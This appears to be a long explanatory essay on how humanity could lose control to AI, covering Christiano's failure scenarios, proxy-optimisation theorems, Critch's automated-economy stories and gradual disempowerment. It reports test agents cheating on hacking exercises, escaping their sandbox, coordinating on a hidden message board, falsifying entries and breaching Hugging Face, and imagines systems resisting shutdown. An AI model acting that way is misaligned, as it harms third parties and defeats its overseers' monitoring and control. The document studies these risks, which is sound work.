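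In Christiano's scenario, influence-seeking systems at first earn money for their owners, give sensible policy advice and try to make people happy. Now and then one fails badly. An automated company might take its investors' money and disappear, or a law enforcement system might defend itself when officials try to switch it off. The catastrophe comes later, when many systems fail together and society has become too dependent on them to recover. Christiano expects this to happen during a crisis such as a war or a major cyberattack. A few systems stop working as intended, which makes the crisis worse and puts other systems in situations even less like those in their training.

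People might also lose control without visible destruction. Military leaders could issue an order that nobody carries out, then find that the systems they would use to respond also ignore them. A commenter on the essay thought readers were wrong to imagine its scenarios without robot armies. If most military power is automated by then, a conflict between AI systems and people would involve those armies.

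One reason to doubt this argument is that unsound systems may have different goals and get in one another's way, so people could use some of them to catch the others. Christiano's chain of failures can happen without a shared plan, since each system only has to respond badly to the disruption the others cause. But people would first have to give AI systems a great deal of control. Nothing so far tests that part of the argument directly, though the incidents of 2026 provide evidence about unintended behaviour and about whether different AI agents would cooperate.

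### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym, with some of its usual safeguards turned off to measure the models' full abilities. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents running on these models escaped the closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model.

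OpenAI invited METR, which evaluates AI systems, to investigate with a researcher from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another used an improvised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report.

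The attack grew out of an attempt to cheat on the exercises. Among the 898 exercises, there were 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and these made up 93% of the ones the agents discussed on the message board. The agents soon found a way to work out the required answers without solving the exercises. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how this scorer worked. In fact, OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

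METR used AI systems to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications carefully, but OpenAI reached a similar conclusion. Its technical report describes the agents' actions as an unintended by-product of trying to solve the exercises. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026).

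This looks much more like score-seeking than a plan for long-term power. But some of the behaviour doesn't fit a purely selfish score-seeker. Several agents risked failing their own exercises so that others could learn something about the scorer. Some of these agents had little to lose, because they already expected the scorer to disqualify them. Others stopped working on their own exercises and began gathering login details and other access that might be useful to the group. They were gaining influence to cheat on a test, and neither investigation reported evidence of a larger ambition.

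The agents generally knew that the attack was outside their task. A few refused to take part, but ethical objections rarely stopped the rest. In its scan, METR found only three to six agents that considered telling a human about the misbehaviour, and none did. The agents often tried to mislead automated systems, and about 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained entries the agents had falsified in small trials. METR found only rare and weak signs that the agents wanted to deceive people. This is some evidence against a hidden long-term plan, though the investigators warned that their AI-assisted search could have missed stronger examples.

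### What caused it

OpenAI's investigation supports the claim that training can reinforce behaviour nobody intended. When the company reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model, it found that complex forms of cheating had become more frequent and that training had rewarded them. It also believes that the secret communication arose from training agents to work together. METR could not check either explanation, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training.

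Opacity played a smaller part in the failure to stop the attack. The agents described what they were doing in language people could understand, often with great excitement. OpenAI had AI monitors that could read such reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Staff had also seen warning signs: one team noticed use of the message board and forbidden internet access in late May, and in late June responders linked suspicious activity to an ExploitGym test but decided they didn't need to stop it. The company could have understood enough to intervene if it had run its monitors on these tests and acted on the warning signs.

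Neither report names competition as a cause. OpenAI may have run these tests without its monitors to save time or computing power, but it doesn't say so, and METR's agreement didn't cover how effective the safeguards were. The attack also didn't depend on competitive deployment, since the main model was an internal one OpenAI did not intend to release. The incident is therefore good evidence that training can produce dangerous unintended behaviour, but it provides little evidence that competition keeps developers from stopping it.

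### Three breaches at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to examine its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The company blamed a "configuration error" that connected the models to the internet, according to bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026).

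These cases are stronger evidence of poor oversight than of unintended goals. The earliest breach happened in April, but Anthropic didn't discover it until late July. The models had instructions to carry out simulated attacks, and Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* says all three wrongly assumed they were still in a simulation. They seem to have pursued roughly the goal Anthropic had given them, but against real targets.

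The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. The behaviour therefore isn't confined to a single test, but we can't tell how common it is without knowing how many tasks the agents completed.

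### How reassuring the developers' figures are

The developers' own figures suggest that such behaviour is rare in normal use. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found six affected, or about one in 23,500. OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could reduce the tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. In simulated coding work, its later model Astra also received fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than its predecessor.

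A low rate can still produce many incidents. If one run in 23,500 went wrong, a service with a million runs a day would have about 43 incidents daily. Most ordinary tasks don't involve attacking anything, so the rate in ordinary use should be much lower than in a hacking test. But agents run far more often in ordinary use than in tests, and customers will give them access to more valuable systems.

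These figures are also better evidence about score-seekers than about a capable power-seeker, which would behave well in this kind of measurement. Developers should still count good results in a model's favour, but they should give more weight to results from checks kept out of training and to evidence from inside the network that agrees with the behaviour.

People disagree about how much of a warning the July attack is. *'Warning shots' for AI*, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, calls it the first known case of a company losing control of its AIs so badly that a human who did what the AIs did would have committed a serious felony. Lowenstein Sandler is more cautious, saying that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that, in her personal opinion, the attack was a major warning shot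 and "might be the last one we get".

OpenAI now requires monitors to read the chain of thought whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing. This would probably have stopped the July attack early, because the agents described it so openly. Monitoring will be less useful for models like Astra that write down less of their reasoning.

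## When AI pursues what is measured instead of what is wanted

A monitor that could read every step of a system's reasoning would raise no alarm if the system openly pursued the target its owners had set, even if that target was a bad one. Organisations often can't measure what they want, so they use a measurable proxy, such as reported crime for actual crime. AI could make them much better at improving the proxy without making them much better at getting what they want. In Christiano's gradual scenario, people lose control over where society is heading in this way.

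### Trial and error needs something to count

Suppose someone wants Bob to vote for Alice. They can try many messages and keep those that work, or build a model that predicts Bob's reactions and search for the message most likely to persuade him. They don't need to know why a message works, because they can see whether it did. Now suppose they want to help Bob work out whether electing Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. They can't check within a week whether they succeeded. Christiano argues in *What failure looks like* that they have to understand what they are doing and why it should help, and that they need this understanding even to learn from new data.

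He gives several pairs of goals that differ in this way:

| Easy to measure | Hard to measure |
|---|---|
| Persuading someone | Helping them find out what is true |
| Making them feel less uncertain | Increasing their knowledge |
| Raising reported life satisfaction | Helping people live well |
| Reducing reported crime | Preventing crime |
| Increasing wealth on paper | Increasing real control over resources |

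The goals on the left are already easier to pursue than those on the right. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap, because it can try a huge number of strategies for any goal that gives quick feedback.

Experiments on political persuasion come close to his first example. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 19 language models could change British adults' views on 707 political issues, with 76,977 participants. In some conversations, the chatbot chose from at least twelve possible replies, sending the one that a second model predicted would shift the person's opinion most. This raised the effect of one small model from about 6 to 9 percentage points. Telling models to supply facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. But the methods that made the models more persuasive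 also made their claims less accurate, so a search for persuasive replies can give people worse information. Because these models had instructions to persuade, the result is weak evidence about ordinary chatbots.

Training for commercial success can have a similar effect. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Misleading or otherwise harmful content became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The amounts were often small and did not always rise. Disinformation in one model's social media posts rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, but in the other's it fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. One model's sales pitches also became more misleading while its sales barely improved.

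### How a police force gets better numbers

Christiano uses law enforcement to illustrate how a useful proxy can start to improve without any real progress. Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year and victims report 60% of them, or 600. The police use an AI system to reduce reports. In the first year, it sends patrols to the right streets at the right times and prevents 100 burglaries, so reports fall to 540. In the second year, it tries a longer reporting form. There are still 900 burglaries, but only 54% of victims finish the form, so reports fall to 486.

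Each change cut reports by 10%, so the system has equal reason to keep both. The second result can occur without anyone intending it. Christiano expects that continuing the search with more powerful systems will eventually lead to hiding police failures, suppressing complaints, and coercing and manipulating citizens.

At first, people can correct this. A police chief who notices the unfinished forms can shorten them and start asking residents directly whether their homes have been burgled. But the system may then learn that residents mention fewer break-ins if they have just received a reassuring message from the police. Someone has to notice that too and work out what to forbid.

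Each correction depends on a person understanding how the system got its result. That understanding becomes harder as the systems used by the police, courts, insurers and news sites adapt to one another. Christiano argues that people will eventually need trial and error to find the corrections as well. But a search for better proxies needs its own measure of success, such as public approval of the reformed police, and that measure can fail in the same way. A large reform would also threaten the numbers that millions of other systems are optimizing, so together they would work against it.

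He doubts there would be a clear moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong. People really would be getting richer for a while, and informed observers could reasonably disagree about whether the AI systems' goals were worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

The argument is weaker where people find out the result for themselves. A family knows when its new refrigerator stops working, regardless of satisfaction survey scores. The argument is stronger where the result takes decades to appear, or where the system can influence the people who judge it.

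### When more of a good thing makes things worse

Employers had this problem long before AI. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) notes that economists, including Holmström and Milgrom in 1991, have modelled it as a conflict between a principal, who sets the incentives, and an agent, whose actions the principal can't fully observe. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) applied this idea to AI and worked out when pursuing a proxy for the intended goal must lead to bad outcomes.

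In the model, the state of the world is a list of L attributes, and people's utility U rises with each of them. Limited resources prevent anyone from maximising them all at once. An AI system receives a proxy that depends on only J of the attributes (J < L), and it keeps changing the world to raise that proxy.

For example, suppose the appliance firm's repair department has 100 units of effort to divide between throughput T, which it measures, and quality Q, which it doesn't. The true value of its work is √T + √Q, so extra effort on either brings diminishing returns.

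| Throughput T | Quality Q | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 99 | 1 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

A manager who sees only the first column sees steady improvement. Moving from 20 to 50 does help, but by 80 the gain is gone. Moving the last unit of effort out of quality loses more than moving the first thirty gained.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the system settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its lowest possible level. The proof is simple. If quality were still above its minimum, the system could shift a little more effort from quality to throughput and get a higher score, so it would not have reached a final state.

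In the repair department, the value never falls below 10, because quality can't fall below zero. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem shows that pursuing any incomplete proxy can push utility below any level under two conditions. The first, compactness, means roughly that any large enough change to the world is either infeasible or leaves utility below whatever level one has picked. The second is that some unmeasured attribute can fall far enough.

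A proxy can also fail by rewarding something that is useful only as a means. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a simple example of an agent that could reach its real goal only occasionally but could collect a small reward at an intermediate step all the time. Its best strategy was to stay at the intermediate step forever.

### Are the conditions realistic?

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it guarantees harm only if an unmeasured attribute can fall far enough. Suppose the repair department starts with 20 units on throughput, 20 on quality and 60 wasted, for a value of 8.9. Putting all 100 into throughput raises the value to 10, though this is still far from the best result.

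Compactness is too strong because it rules out any utility function with a lowest possible value. A proxy can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance. It holds if some unmeasured attribute is now above its minimum, and reducing it to that minimum would leave people worse off than they are now, however the available resources were used. Pursuing the proxy for long enough must then leave people worse off than when they started. The repair department meets this condition if it starts at T = 20 and Q = 80, because without quality it can do no better than 10. The department doesn't meet the condition if it starts with 60 units going to waste. Whether a proxy is dangerous therefore depends partly on how well things are already going.

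The paper's peer reviewers raised other doubts in NeurIPS's published reviews, *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). One objected that the proofs rely heavily on the assumption that more of every attribute is always better. Another doubted that a single fixed formula could capture human preferences. Neth's condition partly avoids the second problem because it requires only a ranking of states, not exact amounts of value. But his result, like the original theorems, doesn't establish how long the harm would take to appear.

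### Changing the target in time

In the repair department, the manager could avoid the harm by changing the target. At T = 20, one more unit of throughput adds about 0.11 to the value and one more unit of quality adds about 0.06, so the manager should reward throughput. At T = 50 they add the same amount, and beyond that the manager should reward quality. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeatedly switching to the attributes that currently matter most can guarantee improvement, if the system doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than people can react.

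But the manager needs to know the true value of each attribute to make the switch, and as one reviewer pointed out, anyone who knew that could give the system the true goal from the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a system that keeps everything outside the proxy constant. The same reviewer objected that such a system might have to keep cutting back a growing tree because its target didn't mention the tree's height.

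Neth considers the less demanding approach of stopping when things start to get worse and looking for a better proxy. This requires only a general sense of whether things are improving, but people may still notice a decline too late. If the repair manager can't detect a fall of less than 5% from the peak, the system will reach about T = 80 before anyone stops it, and the whole gain will have been lost. The damage might also take time to appear, or the manager might blame it on something else.

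Speed makes this worse. If the system moves 10 units of effort a month, a manager who checks after three months finds the department at its best point, T = 50. If it moves 30 a month, the same check comes too late because the department has already reached T = 100. A competitor that checks less often can move faster, so competition discourages the checks that would reveal a failing proxy.

### Companies that stop needing human partners

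In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes where this kind of competition might lead. His scenario, the production web, begins with software that studies a company's accounts and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can direct their staff without them and even settle conflicts between colleagues. Companies that don't automate begin to fall behind.

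People still have plenty of options at this stage. Owners can keep their managers and accept lower profits. Customers can pay a little more to buy from companies that people run. A regulator could require human approval for certain decisions, and the companies would still have staff who knew how to make them.

Next, automated companies start to prefer dealing with one another, because they reply faster, handle more deals at once and negotiate more creatively. The appliance firm's purchasing system might ask a hundred suppliers for quotes and sign with one that answers within a second, so a supplier whose sales manager has to read the request first would lose the order. Critch imagines this trade spreading through materials, construction, real estate and utilities, along with factories whose robots can build almost anything. Owners can still insist on approving contracts, but the delay now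 loses them business. Customers can do less, because most of these deals are between companies and customers see only the lower prices. Regulators can still trace the payments as long as the money goes through ordinary banks.

The automated companies then form a supply chain that needs nothing from companies outside it. One of them develops software that can improve the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace the human workers, who receive generous retirement packages and can no longer strike. In one version of the story, the companies also switch to digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow, and auditors lose the paper trail. In another, the banks automate to keep up, and regulators demand detailed reports on how the companies' spending benefits society. But some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter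 countries have to follow or lose influence, so regulators can do little at this stage without international agreement.

By now, even the boards can't tell whether their companies are serving people or merely keeping them happy. Courts have trouble finding harm, because goods are cheap and competition law focuses on consumer welfare. A government that wanted to shut the companies down would have to fight both them and the people who depend on them, and most customers wouldn't want the shutdown. In a faster version of the story, automated organisations build free houses for a large part of humanity and give cars to homeowners who might otherwise object.

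In the end, the companies no longer need to keep people happy, and their work benefits people less and less. They use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need to survive but machines don't. This last step has the least support. Critch loosely describes each company's goal as maximising production, which would make production the proxy, but he doesn't explain in detail why the owners' wishes would stop mattering. Critics dispute whether that could happen unless the companies' AI systems were misaligned.

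### A process that continues whoever takes part

Critch is interested in what these stories have in common more than in their details. Each involves what he calls a robust agent-agnostic process, which tends to continue despite disruptions and regardless of who carries out each step. He compares it to friends walking to a restaurant. If one stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still gets to the restaurant.

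Critch argues that competition to produce more is such a process. Companies might automate their managers or their engineers first, and banks might automate or companies might find a way around them. In each case, faster producers take business from slower ones. If the appliance firm's directors refused to automate, their customers would go to a competitor that had, and the economy would become almost as automated as before. Critch compares competition to a control loop rather than an agent with a plan. A control loop keeps pushing a system back towards the same result, as a thermostat does with temperature.

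The same thing can happen outside markets. In another of his stories, two countries build AI systems to detect attacks, and each promises to retaliate with overwhelming force. Then one system raises a false alarm. The result is the same whether the system launches the weapons itself or human officers launch them on its advice, because the officers have public orders to retaliate and are left with no other choice.

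Critch chose how each story ends, so several stories with the same ending aren't evidence that the ending is likely. Competition also affects industries differently, and he cites policy research on cases in which companies raced to improve their standards. A process that survives the loss of any one participant may still stop if conditions change for all of them.

This is also why Critch thinks changing the whole group's plan can be easier than persuading one person to leave it. He wants developers to give AI systems strong preferences against pushing people aside, but he thinks society probably also needs less pressure to produce and more cooperative ways for companies to deal with one another. He leaves open how much competitive pressure an industry can safely tolerate.

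## When institutions no longer need people

Critch's automated companies become dangerous once they can do without human workers and trading partners. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this worry to whole societies. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people largely because they have needed people to keep them running, and that AI could end this need. Their argument consists of six claims:

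1. Large social systems now produce roughly what people want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems in line through deliberate acts, such as voting and buying, and also because the systems need human work and thought.
3. If the systems rely less on people, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
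5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift far enough, people will lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

The fourth claim repeats the problem of proxies, so the second and third contain most of what is new. The third is the hardest to check because every economy and state so far has needed people.

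### Being asked and being needed

Suppose a bus company wants to cancel its evening service. Residents can vote for a council that will block the cut, or buy fewer tickets. The company also needs drivers, who live in the town and have to get home at night, so it has to take their needs into account even if nobody campaigns for them.

Kulveit and colleagues call the influence people have through votes and purchases explicit, and the influence they have because institutions need their work and cooperation implicit. An institution's implicit alignment is its tendency to serve people because it needs them. If the bus company buys self-driving buses, it can ignore what drivers want. The residents can still influence it by voting and paying fares, but most of them pay those fares out of wages. If their employers automate too, they will have less to spend, and their explicit influence will also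 shrink.

Being needed has never guaranteed good treatment. States that depended on their populations have still seized property and committed genocide. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that dependence set a limit on mistreatment, because a system that failed to support basic human needs eventually collapsed.

### The economy

In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and payment for labour has stayed near 60% for over a century. Businesses compete to sell people coffee because people have money, and most people have money because somebody needs their work.

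Companies have strong reasons to replace that work. Training a human expert takes years, while copying an AI system takes only computing power. An employer has to pay social contributions and follow safety rules for its staff, but has few such obligations for AI. The expectation of automation can also speed it up. If students think machines will soon do accounting, fewer of them will study it, and firms that can't find accountants will have to automate.

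In relative disempowerment, people might live well on shares, welfare payments or a basic income while having less and less say in economic decisions. GDP would grow quickly, but more and more of it would go towards things like computing centres that serve no human purpose. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. If a computing centre can pay five times as much for a field as a farmer can, food prices have to rise before anyone will keep growing food there. Necessities might become unaffordable even if entertainment stayed cheap.

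### Wages that rise until they collapse

Kulveit and colleagues illustrate the loss of human work with a graph based on a model in Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). In the graph, wages grow for years and then collapse before machines reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means the ability to perform every task people can.

The model divides all work into small tasks that differ in how much computing power a machine needs for them. At any moment, machines can do a share Φ of the tasks, and this share grows as computing improves. Machines and people are equally good at the tasks that both can do. The economy needs all the tasks, and doing more of one makes up poorly for doing too little of another. While labour is scarce, output is

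Y = A·[K^((σ−1)/σ)·Φ^(1/σ) + L^((σ−1)/σ)·(1−Φ)^(1/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

where K is the amount of capital (the machines), L the amount of labour, A productivity, and σ how easily one task can stand in for another. With A = 1, L = 1, K = 10 and σ = 0.5, this simplifies to Y = 1/[Φ²/10 + (1−Φ)²], and the wage is [Y(1−Φ)]².

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
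| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 100% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

At first, automation helps workers because they concentrate on the tasks machines haven't taken over, and their work becomes more valuable because the economy needs both kinds of task. Once machines can do more than about 70% of tasks, too many workers compete for too few tasks. Output still grows by half, but wages fall by almost four-fifths. Wages stop falling when machines can do K/(K + L) of the tasks, or about 91% here. From then on, some people work alongside machines on the same tasks, and a unit of labour earns the same as a unit of capital. The remaining 9% of tasks still require people, but this no longer keeps wages up.

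These figures assume a fixed amount of capital. In the full model, people save and build more machines, which makes labour scarcer again and raises wages. With unlimited capital, the wage in this example could reach 100 when machines can do 90% of the tasks. Once machines can do all the tasks, the wage falls to 1 no matter how much capital there is.

Korinek and Suh simulate four futures. If some tasks always remain too complex for machines and automation proceeds steadily, wages keep rising. If machines can do every task within 20 years, or within five, the economy grows about ten times faster but wages collapse. In the five-year case, the collapse starts in year three, according to *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024). In the fourth future, a burst of automation drives wages down, but they recover because some tasks still require people and investment catches up.

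Which of these futures to expect depends on whether there are tasks machines will never do. Korinek and Suh assume an answer in each simulation, so their model can't be used to predict which future will happen. The model also doesn't show anyone becoming poor, because a single household owns all the labour and capital and ends up richer after its wages collapse. In a real economy, someone who owns no machines would lose most of their income. The model also leaves out politics, so Kulveit and colleagues have to argue separately that low wages lead to little influence.

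### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a collection of ideas, habits and works that compete to spread. Until now, these have spread through people. A useful recipe survives because it helps the people who cook it. Harmful ideas spread too, but an ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. If AI systems can create, select and pass on culture, an idea can survive without human followers.

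One small example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because models reproduce it easily.

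People have good reasons to let AI into their cultural life. An AI companion can offer something like unlimited patience at any hour, which few friends can. AI can also write stories and songs cheaply for one person's taste. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that at work, teams of people and AI might outcompete people working without AI, even if the teams' output no longer reflects human values. Once enough conversation passes through AI, people who avoid AI miss a lot of it.

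Kulveit and colleagues compare relative disempowerment to the position of Indigenous cultures in North America. Modern tools have helped many Indigenous artists make more elaborate work and reach a wider audience, but their cultures remain marginal in the states they live in. Human culture could flourish in the same limited way. In absolute disempowerment, people would no longer understand most of culture or benefit from it, and AI systems might use them in ideological battles that people couldn't follow.

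The argument is least certain about culture. Culture shapes what people want, as Kulveit and colleagues admit, so it is hard to tell when culture has stopped serving people. Someone who grows up with AI companions may prefer them to human ones, and an outsider who calls this a loss is judging by the preferences of an earlier culture.

### The state

A government needs taxpayers to fund it, workers to run it and soldiers to defend it. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this need helped make states more responsive to their people. Countries that wanted skilled workers and motivated armies had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator depends on police officers who could refuse an order, and officials can often apply a harsh law mildly.

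AI offers governments faster administration and a replacement for officials who might take bribes or build their own power bases. Military rivalry adds to the pressure to adopt it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an American command strategy in which AI analyses incoming information to speed up commanders' decisions. The strategy also covers nuclear command and control.

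Under relative disempowerment, a state could be pleasant to live in, with less crime, less petty corruption and better services. Citizens would still vote, but politicians would rely on AI systems to draft and explain the laws. The police could predict protests and prevent them. Under absolute disempowerment, the state would pursue its own survival, govern through laws nobody could understand, and treat human involvement as a security risk.

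Automated police could also leave power with a small group of people. A ruler who can order machines to clear a square doesn't need human officers to obey. Another possibility is that nobody ends up in charge, which would look much the same to most citizens. Kulveit and colleagues think the debate has neglected this possibility and concentrated on the danger of a small group holding power.

### What oil money does to governments

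The closest existing example may be the rentier state, whose government lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its citizens. A ruler with oil money can keep taxes low and pay supporters for their loyalty, so citizens have less reason to demand a say in government and less leverage to get one. If AI profits replaced taxes on wages as a source of revenue, governments everywhere might become similarly independent of their citizens.

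Political scientists disagree about whether oil has this effect. Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, found that dependence on oil and minerals was not associated with weaker democracy. In the version published in 2011, they objected that earlier studies had compared countries over short periods without properly accounting for lasting differences between them. They instead followed countries over time, using data back to 1800. Of the 53 countries that relied on natural resources, eight showed the expected pattern, 19 showed the opposite, and 26 showed no clear pattern.

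Causation could also run the other way. NYU DRI's *An oil purse is a curse, of course?* (2010) describes research by Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte, who argued that conflict and bad institutions make countries dependent on resources.

*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and concluded that each side was partly right. It found no strong effect before the 1970s, when foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. Governments then nationalised the industry, and by one estimate their share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. After 1980, countries without significant oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers. Andersen and Ross also pointed out that the count of 53 countries had no comparison group. The oil producers among them had become somewhat more democratic, but countries without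 oil had changed much more.

Andersen and Ross estimate that about $2,600 of extra oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by one point out of 100 if the break is in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it is in 1984. They think both figures are too low because the calculation includes democracies, and other studies have found that oil helps dictatorships survive but has no average effect on existing democracies.

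This finding limits the comparison with AI. It supports the idea that a government with its own income can more easily refuse its people a say, but gives little reason to think that people in an established democracy would lose theirs. The United States and Canada, for example, are established democracies that have produced significant amounts of oil since at least 1960. The history of nationalisation also suggests that it matters who gets the money. If AI companies kept most of the profits, citizens could lose their leverage as workers without their governments becoming independent of them the way oil states are.

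AI could go much further than oil by also replacing the human soldiers, police and officials that every oil state has still needed. No government has yet been able to do without both its taxpayers and its human security forces, so we can't learn from the studies of oil how such a government would behave.

### How one remedy can weaken another

Taxing AI companies and giving the money to citizens could make up for falling wages, but citizens would still lose leverage over the government. Suppose each citizen pays $10,000 a year in tax before automation. If a million of them stop working in protest for a year, the government loses $10 billion. After automation, each citizen pays no tax and receives $20,000 a year from the state. If a million of them protest then, the government loses no revenue and could save $20 billion a year by cutting off their payments.

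Kulveit and colleagues don't conclude that redistribution is wrong. Without it, many people could end up with nothing. But it solves the economic problem only if citizens keep control of the state, and they would have to keep that control without the economic power that used to help them.

A government that protects people from manipulative AI content gains power over what they read and hear. Giving voters more direct control over the government would help limit that power, but would also make the government more vulnerable to whatever AI had persuaded voters to believe. Companies can use their wealth to influence both voters and the government, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

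But governments did eventually restrict smoking, so one system can also correct another. Kulveit and colleagues show that checks and balances may fail, but not that they usually will. Their argument depends on the stronger claim that AI gives businesses, officials and voters the same incentive at the same time, leaving none of them well placed to restrain the others.

### Shares, votes and property

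People might not need to be useful to keep their influence. A retired person who owns shares, can vote and can go to court has some power without working. In the wage example, the automated economy produces eleven times as much as the economy without machines, so even a small share of its output could support someone well.

Kulveit and colleagues reply with Beren Millidge's point that England's landed aristocrats started the industrial revolution rich and still lost power to entrepreneurs. When an economy grows very fast, owners of much of the old wealth may not be able to keep their position. But this example is about relative disempowerment and doesn't show that owners would be unable to feed themselves.

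For that to happen, ownership would have to fail. Kulveit and colleagues cite the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who considered in 2018 whether people might become too weak to defend their property rights. Shareholders depend on courts and police to enforce their claims, and voters depend on officials to carry out election results. While people still do these jobs, capital income and votes could preserve a lot of human influence, though shares protect only the people who own them. Once AI does these jobs, that influence depends on whether the systems keep enforcing claims and carrying out votes for people who have nothing to offer in return. A society could therefore automate its factories with much less risk than its courts and police.

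### Work that machines leave to people

Comparative advantage is another reason for economists to doubt that people will become irrelevant. Even if machines are better at everything, people can still do the work at which their disadvantage is smallest.

Suppose a machine can produce 20 translations or 10 designs an hour, and a person can produce two translations or half a design. In the time each takes to do one translation, the machine could produce half a design and the person only a quarter. As long as machine time is limited, it makes sense for the person to translate and the machine to design. But the machine could do the person's two translations in six minutes, so a customer won't pay the person more for an hour's work than six minutes of machine time costs. If machine time costs $10 an hour, the person can earn at most $1 an hour, and if it falls to $1, at most ten cents.

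Translations would also become cheaper, so ten cents would buy more. But food and housing also require land, and the person may be competing with machines for it. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, everyone still works after the collapse, and wages never fall below their level in an economy with no machines. The outlook for wages worsens when they add resources that nobody can produce more of, such as minerals.

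Comparative advantage is therefore a good argument against mass unemployment but a weak one against disempowerment. Workers have leverage when replacing them is expensive, and a translator who could be replaced for a few extra cents has very little leverage.

### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) makes the fullest case against Kulveit and colleagues' scenario. He objects that they describe feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow things down. In their scenario, society slides towards catastrophe almost unopposed, which he finds implausible because disruptive technology has repeatedly led to organised resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s.

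People also react to what they expect. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound before. In the same way, fear of advanced AI could change its development before anyone builds it. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which reactions to the expected arrival of AI are strong enough to redirect its development, use or regulation. By late 2026, company leaders were calling for limits on AI and members of Congress were calling for a ban on its most powerful forms, largely because of what they thought it would soon be able to do.

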